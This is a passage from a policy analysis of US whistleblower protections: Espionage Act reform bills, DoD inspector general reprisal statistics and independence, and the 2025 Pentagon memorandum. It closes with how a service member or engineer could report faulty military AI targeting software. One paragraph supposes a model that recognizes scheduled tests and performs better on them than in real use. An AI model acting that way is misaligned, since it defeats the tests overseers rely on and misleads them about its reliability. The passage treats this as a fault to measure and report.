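The bill does not require anyone to complain internally first, limit how much a person may disclose, or make the defense depend on whether the disclosure's harm outweighed its benefit. A leaker who published thousands of unrelated documents along with one that revealed a crime could claim the defense at least for that one, and the bill has no test for judging the rest.

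The bill would also confine the main offenses to "covered persons", who have official access to secrets and have signed a nondisclosure agreement. Those offenses would therefore not apply to the AI developer's uncleared employee or to a reporter. In a memo quoted by The Dissenter, Chip Gibbons of Defending Rights & Dissent, a civil liberties group that helped develop the bill, wrote that it would be "impossible" to charge journalists. That may go too far, because the bill does not amend the Espionage Act's subsection on conspiracy, and conspiracy law can sometimes reach a person who could not commit the crime alone. Prosecutors would probably still have to prove that the journalist shared an intent to cause harm.

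Prosecutors could also use other laws, because the new defense would apply only to charges under sections 793 and 798. Morison and Daniel Hale, for example, also faced charges of stealing government property. A court-martial could still convict the sergeant of disobeying regulations on classified information.

### What became of the bill and the amendment

The House sent H.R. 7930 to its Judiciary Committee. PolicySoup's bill-tracking page, *H.R. 7930 (119th) Legislative Design*, still listed it there in early June, and there has been no public sign of progress since. *Tlaib Introduces Bill to Protect Whistleblowers and Journalists* (2026), from Rashida Tlaib's office, lists support from the American Civil Liberties Union, the Project On Government Oversight and many press-freedom groups, but no Republican cosponsor.

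In June Tlaib tried to attach the same provisions to the annual defense authorization bill, H.R. 8800, through the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). House Rules Committee Democrats' *H.R. 8800* (2026) described the amendment, number 171 of those submitted, as identical to her bill. In July the committee, which decides which amendments members may offer on the House floor, allowed more than 300 but not Tlaib's, so the House never voted on it.

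Members had submitted more than 1,300 amendments, so the omission does not show that the committee considered and rejected the idea. But the committee did allow an amendment from Austin Scott, a Georgia Republican, that proposed criminal penalties for revealing the identities of special operators and others in sensitive military work.

The House then passed the defense bill, as the House Republican Conference announced in *House Republicans Pass FY2027 NDAA to Rebuild America's Arsenal of Freedom* (2026). ASA, a trade association, expected the two chambers to vote on a compromise only after the November elections, according to its summary, *FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*. Negotiators would have little reason to add a proposal that the House had not debated. Tlaib had offered similar amendments to defense bills in 2022 and 2025, and neither became law.

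### The Wyden–Khanna–Massie bill

Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Ro Khanna, both Democrats, introduced a narrower bill in 2020, the Espionage Act Reform Act. Wyden told The Intercept (2020) that espionage made him think of Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to the Soviet Union. The sponsors' main concern was the press. The government had recently charged Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, partly for publishing secrets, and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press warned that nothing in the Espionage Act prevented similar charges against a journalist.

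Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, joined them when they reintroduced the bill in July 2022. *Congressmembers Reintroduce Espionage Act Reform Act* (Popovich, 2022) explains that the bill would protect journalists who solicit, obtain or publish secrets. It would also let every member of Congress receive classified information from whistleblowers on equal terms. Section 798 currently allows people to give Congress information about intercepted communications only when a committee lawfully demands it, which favors the majority party because that party controls the committees.

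The bill would give the analyst more people in Congress to approach, but would not help if the analyst went to a newspaper. Thoelecke notes that people with clearances who have signed nondisclosure agreements would remain liable regardless of their intent. The Knight Institute welcomed the protection for journalists but asked Congress to do more. The bill had a Republican cosponsor but did not advance.

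### Adding conditions to the defense

Some academic proposals would protect leakers but require more of them than H.R. 7930 does. Thoelecke describes one by Yochai Benkler, a Harvard law professor. The defendant would have to show that the exposed conduct reasonably looked illegal or amounted to systemic error, incompetence or malfeasance. The defendant would also need to have taken reasonable steps to limit the harm and used a channel reasonably aimed at informing the public. Prosecutors could defeat the defense only with clear and convincing evidence that the leak caused specific, imminent and substantial harm that outweighed its expected benefits.

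Benkler would have courts presume that disclosures about certain subjects, such as human rights violations and surveillance abuses, are reasonable. For other subjects, a judge could consider what happened after the disclosure, including court rulings, reforms and changes in public opinion. Later reforms are useful evidence that a leak mattered, but a whistleblower cannot know in advance whether anyone will react. Two people who made equally careful decisions could get different verdicts because one story appeared in a busy news week.

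Heidi Kitrosser, a Northwestern law professor, would have courts weigh the public interest in a disclosure against its harm without simply deferring to the government. In an article with David Schulz, she discusses a more modest option, in which judges would consider similar factors only at sentencing. That would avoid arguments about guilt but leave even a fully justified leaker with a conviction.

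Thoelecke would allow Benkler's defense only if the defendant had first tried the official channels or could show that doing so would have been futile. This answers the objection about lawful channels better than H.R. 7930 does. But the requirement needs a time limit, because otherwise an agency could block the defense by never answering. An agency that had received a complaint would also know whom to suspect if the story later appeared in the press.

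### Canada and the United Kingdom

Canada has had a defense with most of these conditions since 2001, in its Security of Information Act, which Parliament renamed in 2024. The defense covers people permanently bound to secrecy, such as intelligence officers, when prosecutors charge them with revealing operational secrets. The leaker must have acted to expose a crime that he or she reasonably believed someone had committed, or was about to commit, while working for the government. The leaker must normally have complained first to a senior official and then to an independent review body, without getting a response within a reasonable time. A judge then weighs the public interest in disclosure against the public interest in secrecy.

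A leaker does not have to make the complaints first if the disclosure was necessary to prevent death or serious injury, but must still have meant to expose a crime. The engineer would probably not meet the requirement about exposing a crime if the official had the power to waive the test, even if the result was dangerous.

No court appears to have decided a case on the Canadian defense. The central question in the 2023 trial of Cameron Ortis, a police intelligence official, was whether he had authority to share secrets. The Canadian law therefore shows that a legislature can write a narrow defense, but not how juries would treat it or whether it would encourage leaks.

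British law has no public-interest defense for intelligence officers. David Shayler, a former officer of the security service MI5, gave secret documents to a newspaper in 1997. In *R v Shayler* (2002), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that he could not plead the public interest under the Official Secrets Act 1989. It found the lack of a defense compatible with the right to free expression because he could have complained to designated officials, or asked permission to publish and challenged a refusal in court. The judges did not require proof that those routes worked well in practice.

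In its 2020 report *Protection of Official Data*, the Law Commission, the official body that advises on legal reform in England and Wales, recommended a public-interest defense. Defendants would be acquitted if they could prove that both the disclosure and the way they made it were in the public interest. The report also proposed an independent commissioner to investigate complaints, so that fewer people would need to leak. Parliament did not include the defense in the National Security Act 2023.

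| Design | Where it appears | What it would decide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative defense based on purpose | H.R. 7930 | Whether the leaker meant to expose a listed problem | No limit on harm |
| Specific intent | H.R. 7930 | Whether the leaker meant to injure the country or help another | Also protects leaks for money or vanity |
| Right to testify about purpose | H.R. 7930 | Whether the jury hears the reason | Cannot acquit anyone by itself |
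| Duty to try channels first | Canada; Thoelecke | Whether the leaker complained or had a good excuse | Delay, and exposure of the source |
| Balance of harm and benefit | Canada; Benkler; Kitrosser | Whether the disclosure was worth its cost | Brings more secrets into court |

A defense that limits harm and requires a timely complaint, with an exception for futility, would meet most of the objections better than H.R. 7930. But it would complicate trials, and a cautious person still could not be sure of acquittal before leaking.

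### Reality Winner's case under two designs

The choice of design could have decided the case of Reality Winner, who received 63 months in prison for leaking one report on Russian election hacking. She would probably have won under H.R. 7930. Prosecutors would have had to prove that she meant to injure the United States or help another country. At a bail hearing, they had quoted private messages in which she said she hated America, but she sent an American news outlet a report that embarrassed Russia. She could also have used the affirmative defense, which covers "any violation of any law" and does not require the violator to be an American official, so Russian hacking would arguably qualify.

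Thoelecke's version would have been much harder for her to use. Benkler's defense is meant for leaks that expose a government's failures, so she would have had to argue that keeping the report secret left election officials without a warning they needed. She apparently did not complain to an inspector general first. She could have argued that a complaint would be futile, since an inspector general investigates wrongdoing and keeping a foreign intelligence report secret is normally lawful. A judge might have accepted that argument, but many judges would have said she should at least have tried.

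Even a doubtful defense would have changed her plea negotiations. If prosecutors had risked losing at trial, they might have offered her a shorter sentence or a lesser charge.

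## How often do reprisal complaints succeed, and how independent are the investigators?

Opponents of a public-interest defense argue that people with concerns should use the lawful channels. Whether that is a fair expectation depends on what happens to those who do. The best public evidence comes from the DoD inspector general's semiannual reports to Congress on the reprisal complaints the office has investigated.

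### The newest counts

In the fiscal year ending September 30, 2025, the office closed 20 reprisal investigations and substantiated three. It also closed six restriction investigations and substantiated three. The first-half figures come from DoD OIG (2025) and the second-half figures from DoD OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress*.

| Period | Reprisal investigations closed | Substantiated | Restriction investigations closed | Substantiated |
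|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024–March 2025 | 11 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| April–September 2025 | 9 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Fiscal 2025 | 20 | 3 (15%) | 6 | 3 (50%) |

Three successes in 20 cases give a very uncertain estimate of the long-run success rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3 to 38 percent.

The reprisal figures combine complaints from service members, civilian employees, contractors' employees and tenants of privatized military housing, so they do not give separate rates for the sergeant and the engineer in the targeting example. The only reprisal complaint the office substantiated in the second half of the year was against a contractor, Honeywell.

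Restriction cases concern only service members, and they can be easier to prove because the evidence may be a single document. In a letter of instruction, a Navy captain at Pearl Harbor told a lieutenant commander to "not communicate" with "other entities" on certain matters. Investigators found that the lack of an exception for Congress or inspectors general was enough to prove restriction. In the case of the Air Force colonel and the Army major, investigators relied on the colonel's words, rank and dismissive manner.

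For the following six months, DoW OIG's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2026), published in May under the office's new name, gives a combined total of 15 investigations into reprisal, restriction and misconduct by senior officials. Its summary does not break that total down by type or outcome.

The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG) investigates only a small share of the department's reprisal and restriction cases itself. Between April and September 2024, it released three investigations and oversaw 138 more by inspectors general in the services and defense agencies, according to its *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2024). A service member who complains is therefore more likely to deal with an investigator from their own service than with DoD OIG staff.

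### Why one rate is 15 percent and another is 3 percent

The Congressional Research Service's 2020 paper on military whistleblowers gives a much lower substantiation rate, 3.27 percent for fiscal 2017 to 2019. That rate appears to be the share of all closed complaints that were substantiated, while the 15 percent figure covers only complaints that DoD OIG fully investigated. The different years probably explain little of the gap.

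Complaint totals are harder to find than investigation totals. Whistleblower Network News' *DoD OIG Releases FY 2021 Whistleblower Program Data* reports that the department received 1,680 reprisal and restriction complaints and closed 1,676. A more recent DoD OIG fact sheet, apparently for fiscal 2025, lists 22,341 hotline contacts and 9,609 cases referred for action. Reprisal and restriction made up 15 percent of the allegations. If each case contained one allegation, that would be about 1,440 complaints, but many cases probably contain several.

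If the pace of 141 investigations in six months of 2024 held all year, there would be about 280, or one for every six complaints. Of 1,000 people who complain, about 170 would get a full investigation. If investigators substantiated 15 percent of those cases, about 25 people would succeed, or 2.5 percent of those who complained. This estimate mixes different years and different investigators, but it is close to the Congressional Research Service's figure.

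The lower rate is more useful to a service member deciding whether to file, because it includes the risk that the complaint won't be fully investigated. The higher rate is better for judging how investigators decide the cases they examine closely.

Both rates leave out settlements. The same fact sheet appears to list 54 reprisal settlements reached through alternative dispute resolution, in which the two sides negotiate with a neutral person's help, compared with the three reprisal complaints DoD OIG substantiated in fiscal 2025. A settlement can get someone a clean record or money quickly, but it does not establish that anyone committed reprisal, and the public cannot see whether the terms were good.

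### The comparison with civilian whistleblowers

Critics often contrast the military system's 3 percent success rate with rates of 10 to 30 percent for civilian whistleblowers. If the civilian range covers only cases that reached a hearing or a decision on the merits, the comparison is unfair, because the weakest complaints had already been dropped. The closest military equivalent would then be the 15 percent success rate for full investigations, which falls within the civilian range.

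A fair comparison would follow everyone who complained in a given year under each system and count every favorable result, including settlements. Civilians might still do better, because they have a lighter burden of proof and can take their case to a board and a court. But the published rates do not establish that they are three to ten times as likely to succeed.

### Weak complaints, a heavy burden or poor investigations

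Most complaints fail before the burden of proof matters. In fiscal 2011, DoD OIG's military reprisal unit dismissed about 70 percent of its complaints after a preliminary inquiry, according to POGO's *Pentagon Watchdogs Rarely Side with Military Whistleblowers*. From fiscal 2013 to 2015, the office dismissed 91 percent of complaints from civilian employees, contractors and subcontractors without an investigation, according to POGO's *Watchdog Finds Majority of Pentagon Whistleblowers Out of Luck*.

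The 91 percent figure probably overstates how often people lose their only chance of an investigation, because it combines civilian employees with contractors' employees. DoD OIG usually tells civilian employees to go to the Office of Special Counsel, which can obtain stronger remedies for them, so a dismissal may only mean that the complaint belongs there. Contractors' employees do not have that alternative.

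The burden of proof matters mainly after a full investigation, when the evidence is mixed. In the estimate above, raising the success rate in full investigations from 15 to 30 percent would increase successes from about 25 to 50 per 1,000 complaints, but 830 people would still not have had a full investigation.

Many of the dismissed complaints are probably weak. Someone who gets an unfair evaluation may sincerely call it reprisal even though the supervisor didn't know they had reported anything. FEDweek's *Timeliness Confidentiality Concerns Raised for DoD Whistleblowers* describes a review of 125 cases that DoD OIG dismissed without investigation. The review found that the office had generally met the main documentation requirements, which makes it less likely that staff were dismissing complaints without considering them. But a fully documented decision can still be wrong, for example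 if the evaluator accepted a commander's denial without looking at his emails.

There is also direct but old evidence of poor work, from a 2015 Government Accountability Office (GAO) review of military cases. POGO's *Letter to Pentagon Watchdog To Address Internal Misconduct* cites GAO's finding that 43 percent of the cases DoD OIG had coded as "fully investigated" in fiscal 2013 were not. DoD OIG also had no record of 22 percent of the services' investigations that GAO checked, partly because the services' computer systems were not connected to its own.

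POGO feared that staff had deliberately miscoded some cases. The disconnected systems suggest disorganization at least as much as deceit, but miscoding distorts the statistics either way. Suppose the office recorded 100 full investigations and 10 substantiated complaints. If 43 of those investigations were not real and all 10 substantiated complaints came from the other 57, the success rate for real investigations would be almost 18 percent, not 10. The official rate would make investigators seem less likely to substantiate complaints than they were, and it would hide the fact that 43 people never got the investigations recorded for them.

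Weak complaints look like the largest single reason for the low overall success rate, because so many fail at a stage where the legal threshold is low. But poor screening could produce the same pattern. The best test would be for outside reviewers to re-decide a random sample of dismissed complaints.

### How long complainants wait

GAO's *Military Whistleblower Protection* (2015) found that DoD OIG took an average of 526 days to complete the military reprisal investigations it closed in fiscal 2013 and 2014, compared with the department's target of 180 days. In about 47 percent of delayed cases, GAO found no evidence that the service member had received the notice of delay that the law then required.

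Those figures are more than a decade old. The Goldbelt case took 867 days, so very long investigations still happen, but one case cannot show whether the average has improved.

Delay hurts the complainant more than the organization. A sergeant who loses her post may go before a promotion board, or leave the service, before the report is finished. The accused person may also leave, as happened in one of the Navy cases from fiscal 2025. Delay also hurts commanders who did nothing wrong, because their next promotion has to wait for the result. This became one of the department's main arguments for changing the process.

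### What people receive when they win

The two fiscal 2025 reports also record what happened after DoD OIG substantiated a complaint.

| Case | Result reported in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Army Cyber Command, Virginia | Back pay, $66,033 in legal fees, $238,068 in damages, a corrected record, restored leave and a service award |
| Aviation brigade, Colorado | Permanent reprimand for the offender |
| Air Force Reserve squadron, Indiana | Letter of reprimand for the offender |
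| Navy Cyberwarfare Development Group, Maryland | No action, because the complainant had already been made whole and the offender had retired |
| Georgia Army National Guard (restriction) | No action against the offender |
| Honeywell; L.C. Industries; Hanscom Air Force Base | Still open in August or September |

A successful complaint can bring substantial relief. In the Army Cyber Command case, the Army removed the employee's termination from his file, but it did not report doing so until February 2025, more than a year after the inspector general's report.

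The two contractor cases were still open, although the law gives the agency head 30 days to grant or deny relief. DoD OIG had sent its Honeywell report that spring, and an Air Force office was still reviewing it in August. The L.C. Industries case was on hold until a lawsuit ended. An employee in this position can still go to court.

Service members depend on their department's willingness to act. In the Georgia case, investigators found that someone had broken the law, but the Army closed the matter without punishing that person.

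### The intelligence agencies

The analyst would find less evidence. In 2020 GAO reviewed the inspectors general of six intelligence organizations, including the CIA, the National Security Agency and the ICIG's office. They received 5,794 complaints in fiscal 2017 and 2018 and opened 960 investigations, again about one in six. By August 2019 they had closed 873, taking an average of 113 to 410 days depending on the office. The 87 still open had been running for an average of 589 days.

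GAO's totals include complaints of every kind, from false timesheets to contract fraud, so they cannot show how often whistleblowers prove reprisal. *The Daily Beast* reported in 2018 that reviewers in the ICIG's office had examined about 190 reprisal cases at six agencies and found only one that had ended in the whistleblower's favor, after 742 days. The office's acting head had stopped the study before it was finished.

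One success in 190 is about half of one percent, well below even the lowest military figure. But some of the cases were still open, so the rate for finished cases must have been somewhat higher. The study was never published, so outsiders cannot check how the reviewers chose the cases or whether they counted settlements. If the report is roughly accurate, an intelligence employee had almost no chance of an official finding of reprisal in those years.

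Recent case counts are too small to show whether this has changed. AFCEA's *NSA Office of the Inspector General Releases 2nd Semiannual Report for 2024* notes that the NSA's inspector general completed four reprisal investigations between April and September 2024, so a single different outcome would move the rate by 25 percentage points.

The general rates may be a poor guide for someone whose evidence is classified, because many substantiated Defense Department cases come from ordinary workplaces. The investigations DoW OIG published in 2026 included one at a recreation department on an Army post and another at an Air Force base golf course. Some substantiated cases do come from secret work, including fiscal 2025 cases at the Navy's cyberwarfare group at Fort Meade, a military intelligence battalion in Georgia and a special operations headquarters in Hawaii.

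### Who the investigators answer to

The DoD inspector general has more legal independence than the officers who handle most military complaints. The President appoints the DoD inspector general with the Senate's consent. The Secretary of Defense can stop one of the office's investigations only on certain national security grounds, and the inspector general must then notify Congress. The services' inspectors general are senior officers who work for the civilian secretary of their department, the official who would have to act on a finding of reprisal.

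DoD OIG checks that arrangement by reviewing the services' reprisal reports. It also tends to handle cases against the most senior people itself. In fiscal 2025 it did not substantiate the allegations against any of the five generals and admirals described in its summaries. One was a rear admiral accused of punishing a captain who had disputed the official account of a SEAL candidate's death. These outcomes could reflect weak complaints or reluctance to find against powerful officers, and the summaries are too short to show which. The office did find against a colonel and a Navy captain in its restriction cases.

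The services have also been careless with confidentiality. FEDweek reports that the Air Force inspector general's system let users in other parts of the department see complainants' identities, and that Marine Corps staff could see other offices' cases. The agencies had fixed some of these problems.

### The removals of January 2025

On January 24, 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including Robert Storch, the DoD inspector general. A law Congress strengthened in 2022 requires a President to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each removal. The White House cited changing priorities but gave Congress neither the notice nor the detailed reasons.

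Storch and seven others sued. On September 24, 2025, U.S. District Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals were unlawful, but she did not reinstate the eight. She reasoned that the President could give the required notice and remove them again 30 days later.

Her reasoning limits what the 2022 law can do for a whistleblower. The law requires a President to explain a removal and gives Congress a month to object, but the reason does not have to be a good one. An inspector general investigating something embarrassing to the President knows this, and so does anyone deciding whether to trust that office with a complaint.

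The Partnership for Public Service's *Weakening the watchdogs* reports that more than 70 percent of the inspector general posts that require Senate confirmation were vacant in 2026, compared with 32 percent when Trump took office. It also describes a fiscal 2027 budget proposal that would cut the offices' funding. However, Platte Moring and Christopher Fox now hold the two formerly vacant posts that matter most to the people in the targeting example, Moring as DoD inspector general and Fox as ICIG.

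Fox had worked as an aide to Gabbard before he took office. An employee who accused Gabbard's office of reprisal might therefore have had to ask her former aide to convene and chair the outside review panel. His record in the delayed complaint about Gabbard is mixed, since he pressed her for the missing directions but also doubted that the complaint was urgent. Previous service under the DNI does not prove bias, but it gives complainants reason to worry because the ICIG's decision is often final.

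### Signs of independence and of pressure

The number of investigations DoD OIG completed did not obviously fall after Storch's removal. Counting reprisal, restriction and senior-official cases together, it finished 14 in the six months that included the dismissal, 16 in the next six and 15 in the six after that. However, investigators had opened many of these cases under Storch, so any effect of his removal would take time to show in the totals. A cautious office might also accept fewer complaints against senior people without closing fewer cases, and these totals would not show that change.

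Steven Stebbins, then the acting inspector general, reported no attempt by the department to interfere with his office's independence between April and September 2025. The President could have replaced him easily, which gave him some reason to avoid a public quarrel. The office's actions are therefore better evidence of its independence than his statement.

The most important test of DoD OIG's independence was its evaluation of Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth's messages on Signal, a commercial messaging app, about a planned strike in Yemen. In a report dated December 2, 2025, DoD OIG (2025) concluded that some of the information he sent from his personal phone matched information that the military's regional command had classified as Secret. An office completely under Hegseth's control would probably not have published that finding. However, Hegseth declined an interview and gave investigators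 a written statement instead.

The case also had unusual protection because the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the Senate Armed Services Committee had jointly asked for the evaluation, and the messages were already public. The sergeant's complaint about a targeting aid would have neither advantage.

Staffing may be a more ordinary threat. Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* found that inspectors general across the government were doing less oversight as their staffs shrank, and that their semiannual reports were reaching the public later. It names the 2025 government shutdown as a likely contributor. The delay was small at the Defense Department, where DoD OIG's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2025) appeared on December 20, within the legal limit but 25 days later in the year than its 2024 equivalent.

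### The September 2025 memorandum

On September 30, 2025, Hegseth told generals and admirals at Quantico, Virginia, that the inspector general process had been "weaponized, putting complainers, ideologues and poor performers in the driver's seat". He promised an end to frivolous complaints, anonymous complaints and repeat complainants, and signed a memorandum on the subject the same day.

The memorandum gives inspectors general seven days to judge whether a complaint is credible and calls for updates every 14 days. It also has them track people who repeatedly file unfounded complaints. The department's reason is that long investigations of baseless claims stall the careers of good officers and make commanders afraid to enforce standards.

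The 526 days that GAO reported would be a long time for an innocent commander to wait, and regular updates would help both sides. A complaint can fail because the evidence was evenly balanced or because the commander had a lawful reason that the complainant could not have known about, so the low substantiation rate does not show that most complaints are frivolous.

Critics, including whistleblower advocates and military lawyers, say the policy will discourage reporting. The seven-day limit is a particular problem for classified work. If the sergeant reports that the targeting aid gives false confidence scores, an inspector general may need more than a week just to find a cleared technical expert and obtain the test results. An investigator under time pressure might dismiss the complaint because the evidence has not yet arrived.

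Tracking repeat complainants could also flag people with valid complaints. Reprisal often comes in stages, such as a transfer, then a poor evaluation, then a missed promotion, and someone may file after each one. If the first complaint fails for lack of evidence, an investigator might treat the later ones as a nuisance even though the complaints together show a pattern.

A ban on anonymous complaints would affect reprisal cases less than the original warnings, because an investigator has to know who the victim of a reprisal is. An operator who is afraid of the commander might report a dangerous fault only if the report is anonymous, and the fault is just as dangerous whoever reports it.

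The memorandum cannot override the MWPA, so a service inspector general's quick decision that a reprisal complaint is not credible should still go to DoD OIG for approval. The protection this offers will depend on whether DoD OIG has enough staff to reject bad dismissals and is willing to do so.

### Polygraphs and nondisclosure agreements

The next day *The Washington Post* reported that the Pentagon was preparing further measures against leaks. Draft documents called for random polygraph tests and for nondisclosure agreements for more than 5,000 service members, civilian employees and contractors in the Secretary's office and the Joint Staff, which supports the country's top military officers. The Pentagon's spokesman disputed the report, and the drafts are evidence of what officials were considering, not of rules in force.

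The proposed agreement would forbid signers to release nonpublic information without approval or outside a defined process. This is much broader than a promise to protect classified information, and could seem to cover an unclassified letter to a senator about a failed test. If the agreement did not mention the exceptions for Congress and inspectors general, thousands of people would be in the same position as the lieutenant commander at Pearl Harbor.

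Polygraphs create a different risk. An examiner looking for leaks might ask whether an analyst has discussed secret work with anyone outside the office. An analyst who has lawfully spoken to an inspector general would have to reveal the contact, refuse to answer or lie, and any of these could damage the analyst's standing.

Polygraph tests also flag many innocent people when few of those tested are guilty. The National Research Council illustrated this in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) with an example of 10,000 employees, including 10 spies. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also flag about 1,600 innocent people. At the same accuracy, testing 5,000 people, including five leakers, would catch four leakers and wrongly flag about 800 people. A whistleblower among those 800 could lose a clearance on seemingly neutral security grounds, and under *Egan* a court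 could not examine whether the suspicion was justified.

### Whether people are complaining less

The public figures do not yet show whether any of this has discouraged complaints. The rough estimate of 1,440 reprisal and restriction complaints for fiscal 2025 is about 14 percent below the total for fiscal 2021, but the two numbers measure different things. Hegseth also issued his memorandum on the last day of fiscal 2025, too late to affect that year's total.

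The first full year under the memorandum ended on September 30, 2026. By law, the inspector general had until October 31 to send the next semiannual report to the Secretary, who then has 30 days to give it to Congress and another 60 to make it public, so it should appear by late January 2027. A sharp fall in complaints could mean that people had less to report or that they were afraid to file. A survey asking service members whether they had seen wrongdoing and kept quiet would help distinguish between these explanations.

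## What could someone do who sees unsafe behavior in a military AI system?

The September 2025 memorandum gives a military inspector general seven days to judge whether a complaint is credible, which is very little time to examine targeting software. The four people who noticed the fault therefore need to write a report that someone with no training in AI can check quickly, and each has to send it to a recipient covered by the statute that applies to them.

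### Measuring the failure

A confidence score is useful only if it matches how often the software is right. Suppose that before technicians replaced the sensor, the sergeant's unit checked 200 objects that scored 90 percent or higher and found that 184 (92 percent) were real military targets. After the replacement, the unit checked another 200 objects with scores in that range and found that only 124 (62 percent) were. The drop is 30 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 22 to 38 points, so chance cannot plausibly explain it.

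A few errors would be much weaker evidence. Even if the software is right on 92 percent of high-scoring objects, a batch of ten will contain two or more errors almost one time in five. If the sergeant reports only two errors, the program office can reply that this is normal. She doesn't have to do the statistics, because the law requires only a reasonable belief. But she can ask the investigator to compare the records from before and after the replacement.

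A good report would state what changed, what the software now does, how often, and who could get hurt. For example, the sergeant could write that, since the new sensor arrived, the software has given high scores to objects that are plainly not targets, that it failed the test meant to catch this, and that operators get no warning before they recommend a strike. An enemy could use those facts, so she should write that version on a classified system.

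The developer's employee might instead worry that the model can recognize a test and performs better during it than in real use. An inspector general would have great difficulty checking this claim because it concerns why the model behaves as it does. If the employee has no evidence beyond a general theory about AI, a disinterested observer might call the belief speculation, and the law might not protect the report. The danger would also be hard to describe as specific.

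The same worry is much easier to report once the employee can support it with a measurement. If the model identifies 95 percent of objects correctly in scheduled tests but only 70 percent in unannounced tests with similar images, the employee can report the gap and the risk of relying on the scheduled tests. The model may be detecting the scheduled tests, or it may have seen their images during training. The employee doesn't need to know which, because the software is unreliable either way.

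### Did the waiver break a rule?

The most relevant policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which was updated in 2023. The department says the directive aims to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. Some autonomous weapons need a senior review before formal development and another before fielding. The directive also requires realistic testing, and new testing after the system changes, to make sure that critical safety features still work.

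After technicians replaced the sensor, the software failed a test and an official waived the result. The engineer could have reported a fairly clear violation if nobody had tested the software after the replacement. Whether the waiver broke a rule depends on whether the official had the power to waive this test, followed the required steps and knew the real result. A waiver based on an incomplete test report is much easier to challenge than one signed by an official who understood the risk.

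The directive may not cover the software. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This software only marks objects for an operator. The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, including some that point out possible targets to a human, but a program lawyer could argue that image-analysis software is not part of a weapon. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) points to a general lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

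The directive may also change soon. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued in June, ordered an update within 90 days, or by early September. No public report of a new version had appeared by early December, but anyone who wants to accuse an official of breaking the directive should first check which version is in force.

NSPM-11 directs agencies to make sure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The targeting software doesn't meet the memorandum's definition of reliability, which is the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. However, the memorandum does not set a maximum error rate or forbid waivers. A whistleblower could cite it to show that the fault matters, but an accusation that the official broke NSPM-11 would be weak by itself.

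Some recent rules allow officials to skip tests. One is a memorandum that Defense Secretary Hegseth signed on September 28, 2026, which applies only to counter-drone systems. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, it bars the services from repeating a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. It also requires officials to grant interim approval when testing indicates low or manageable risk. If the targeting software were part of a counter-drone system, the engineer would have to argue that the new sensor was a material change to get another review. The rise in errors would be good evidence of that, and a failed test is unlikely to indicate low risk.

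Other rules are specific enough to make a violation obvious. Since September 8, 2026, Pentagon guidance has required a human to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical software functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Suppose the engineer discovers that a coding assistant rewrote the code that calculates confidence scores and nobody reviewed the change. If the guidance applies to the contract, the engineer could report that violation before anyone knows whether the new code works.

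### What happened to the 2024 rules

President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 in October 2024, together with a framework for managing the risks of AI in national security work. NSPM-11 rescinds and replaces the memorandum "and associated guidance". That phrase almost certainly includes the framework, though NSPM-11 does not name it, so the framework's provisions on reporting problems probably no longer bind agencies. Agencies may still have internal rules that they wrote to carry out the framework, at least until they replace them.

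NSPM-11 sets a 90-day deadline for a new policy on AI in national security systems, which must include "implementation and reporting requirements". Those requirements could include a channel for employees to report faults, or they could cover only reports from agencies to the White House. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, argues that NSPM-11 gives agencies little information on how to keep their use of AI consistent with constitutional rights and privacy law.

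NSPM-11 also calls for a classified annex. If an official breaks a rule in that annex, an employee may have to report the violation through a secure channel, even if the software and its flaw are unclassified.

The whistleblower statutes, which Congress passed separately, remain in force. The change mainly affects which rules a whistleblower can accuse an official of breaking.

### When no rule forbids the behavior

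The main statutes for the sergeant, the analyst and the engineer all protect reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the waiver was lawful and no one broke a rule. A report that the software gives high scores to objects that are plainly not targets fits this ground well, because the harm is serious, the software is in use now, and the report can identify the conditions in which the software fails.

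It is less certain who counts as the "public". An agency lawyer might argue that the word does not cover civilians in a foreign war zone. A whistleblower can avoid much of this dispute by also describing the danger to American troops, whom the software could mistake for the enemy.

Gross mismanagement is harder to show. In civilian cases it means a management decision, or a failure to act, that creates a substantial risk of significant harm to the agency's ability to carry out its mission. A decision that reasonable people could debate does not qualify. An official might defend the waiver by saying that troops needed the software immediately and that the old method was even less accurate. Keeping the test failure from the operators would be much harder to defend, because a warning would at least have let them check high-scoring objects more carefully. A report of mismanagement would therefore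 be stronger if it focused on the missing warning.

| Ground for the report | Best fact to report | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| Violation of a rule | The official lacked the power to waive the test, or did not see the full result | The waiver was valid, or the directive does not cover the software |
| Gross mismanagement | Nobody warned the operators | The software was still better than the alternative |
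| Substantial and specific danger | High scores on objects that are not targets | The people at risk are not the "public", or the errors are too rare |
| Urgent concern | The errors are entering intelligence reports | The fault concerns a weapon, not an intelligence activity |

A report can cite more than one ground. If the sergeant writes only that the waiver was illegal, an investigator who finds it legal may stop there. If she also describes the danger, the investigator still has that danger to examine.

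### The sergeant

The sergeant can tell her commander about the danger. This is probably the fastest way to stop the crew from relying on the scores, and the MWPA protects the report because he is in her chain of command. If he does nothing, she can report it to her service's inspector general or the DoD inspector general.

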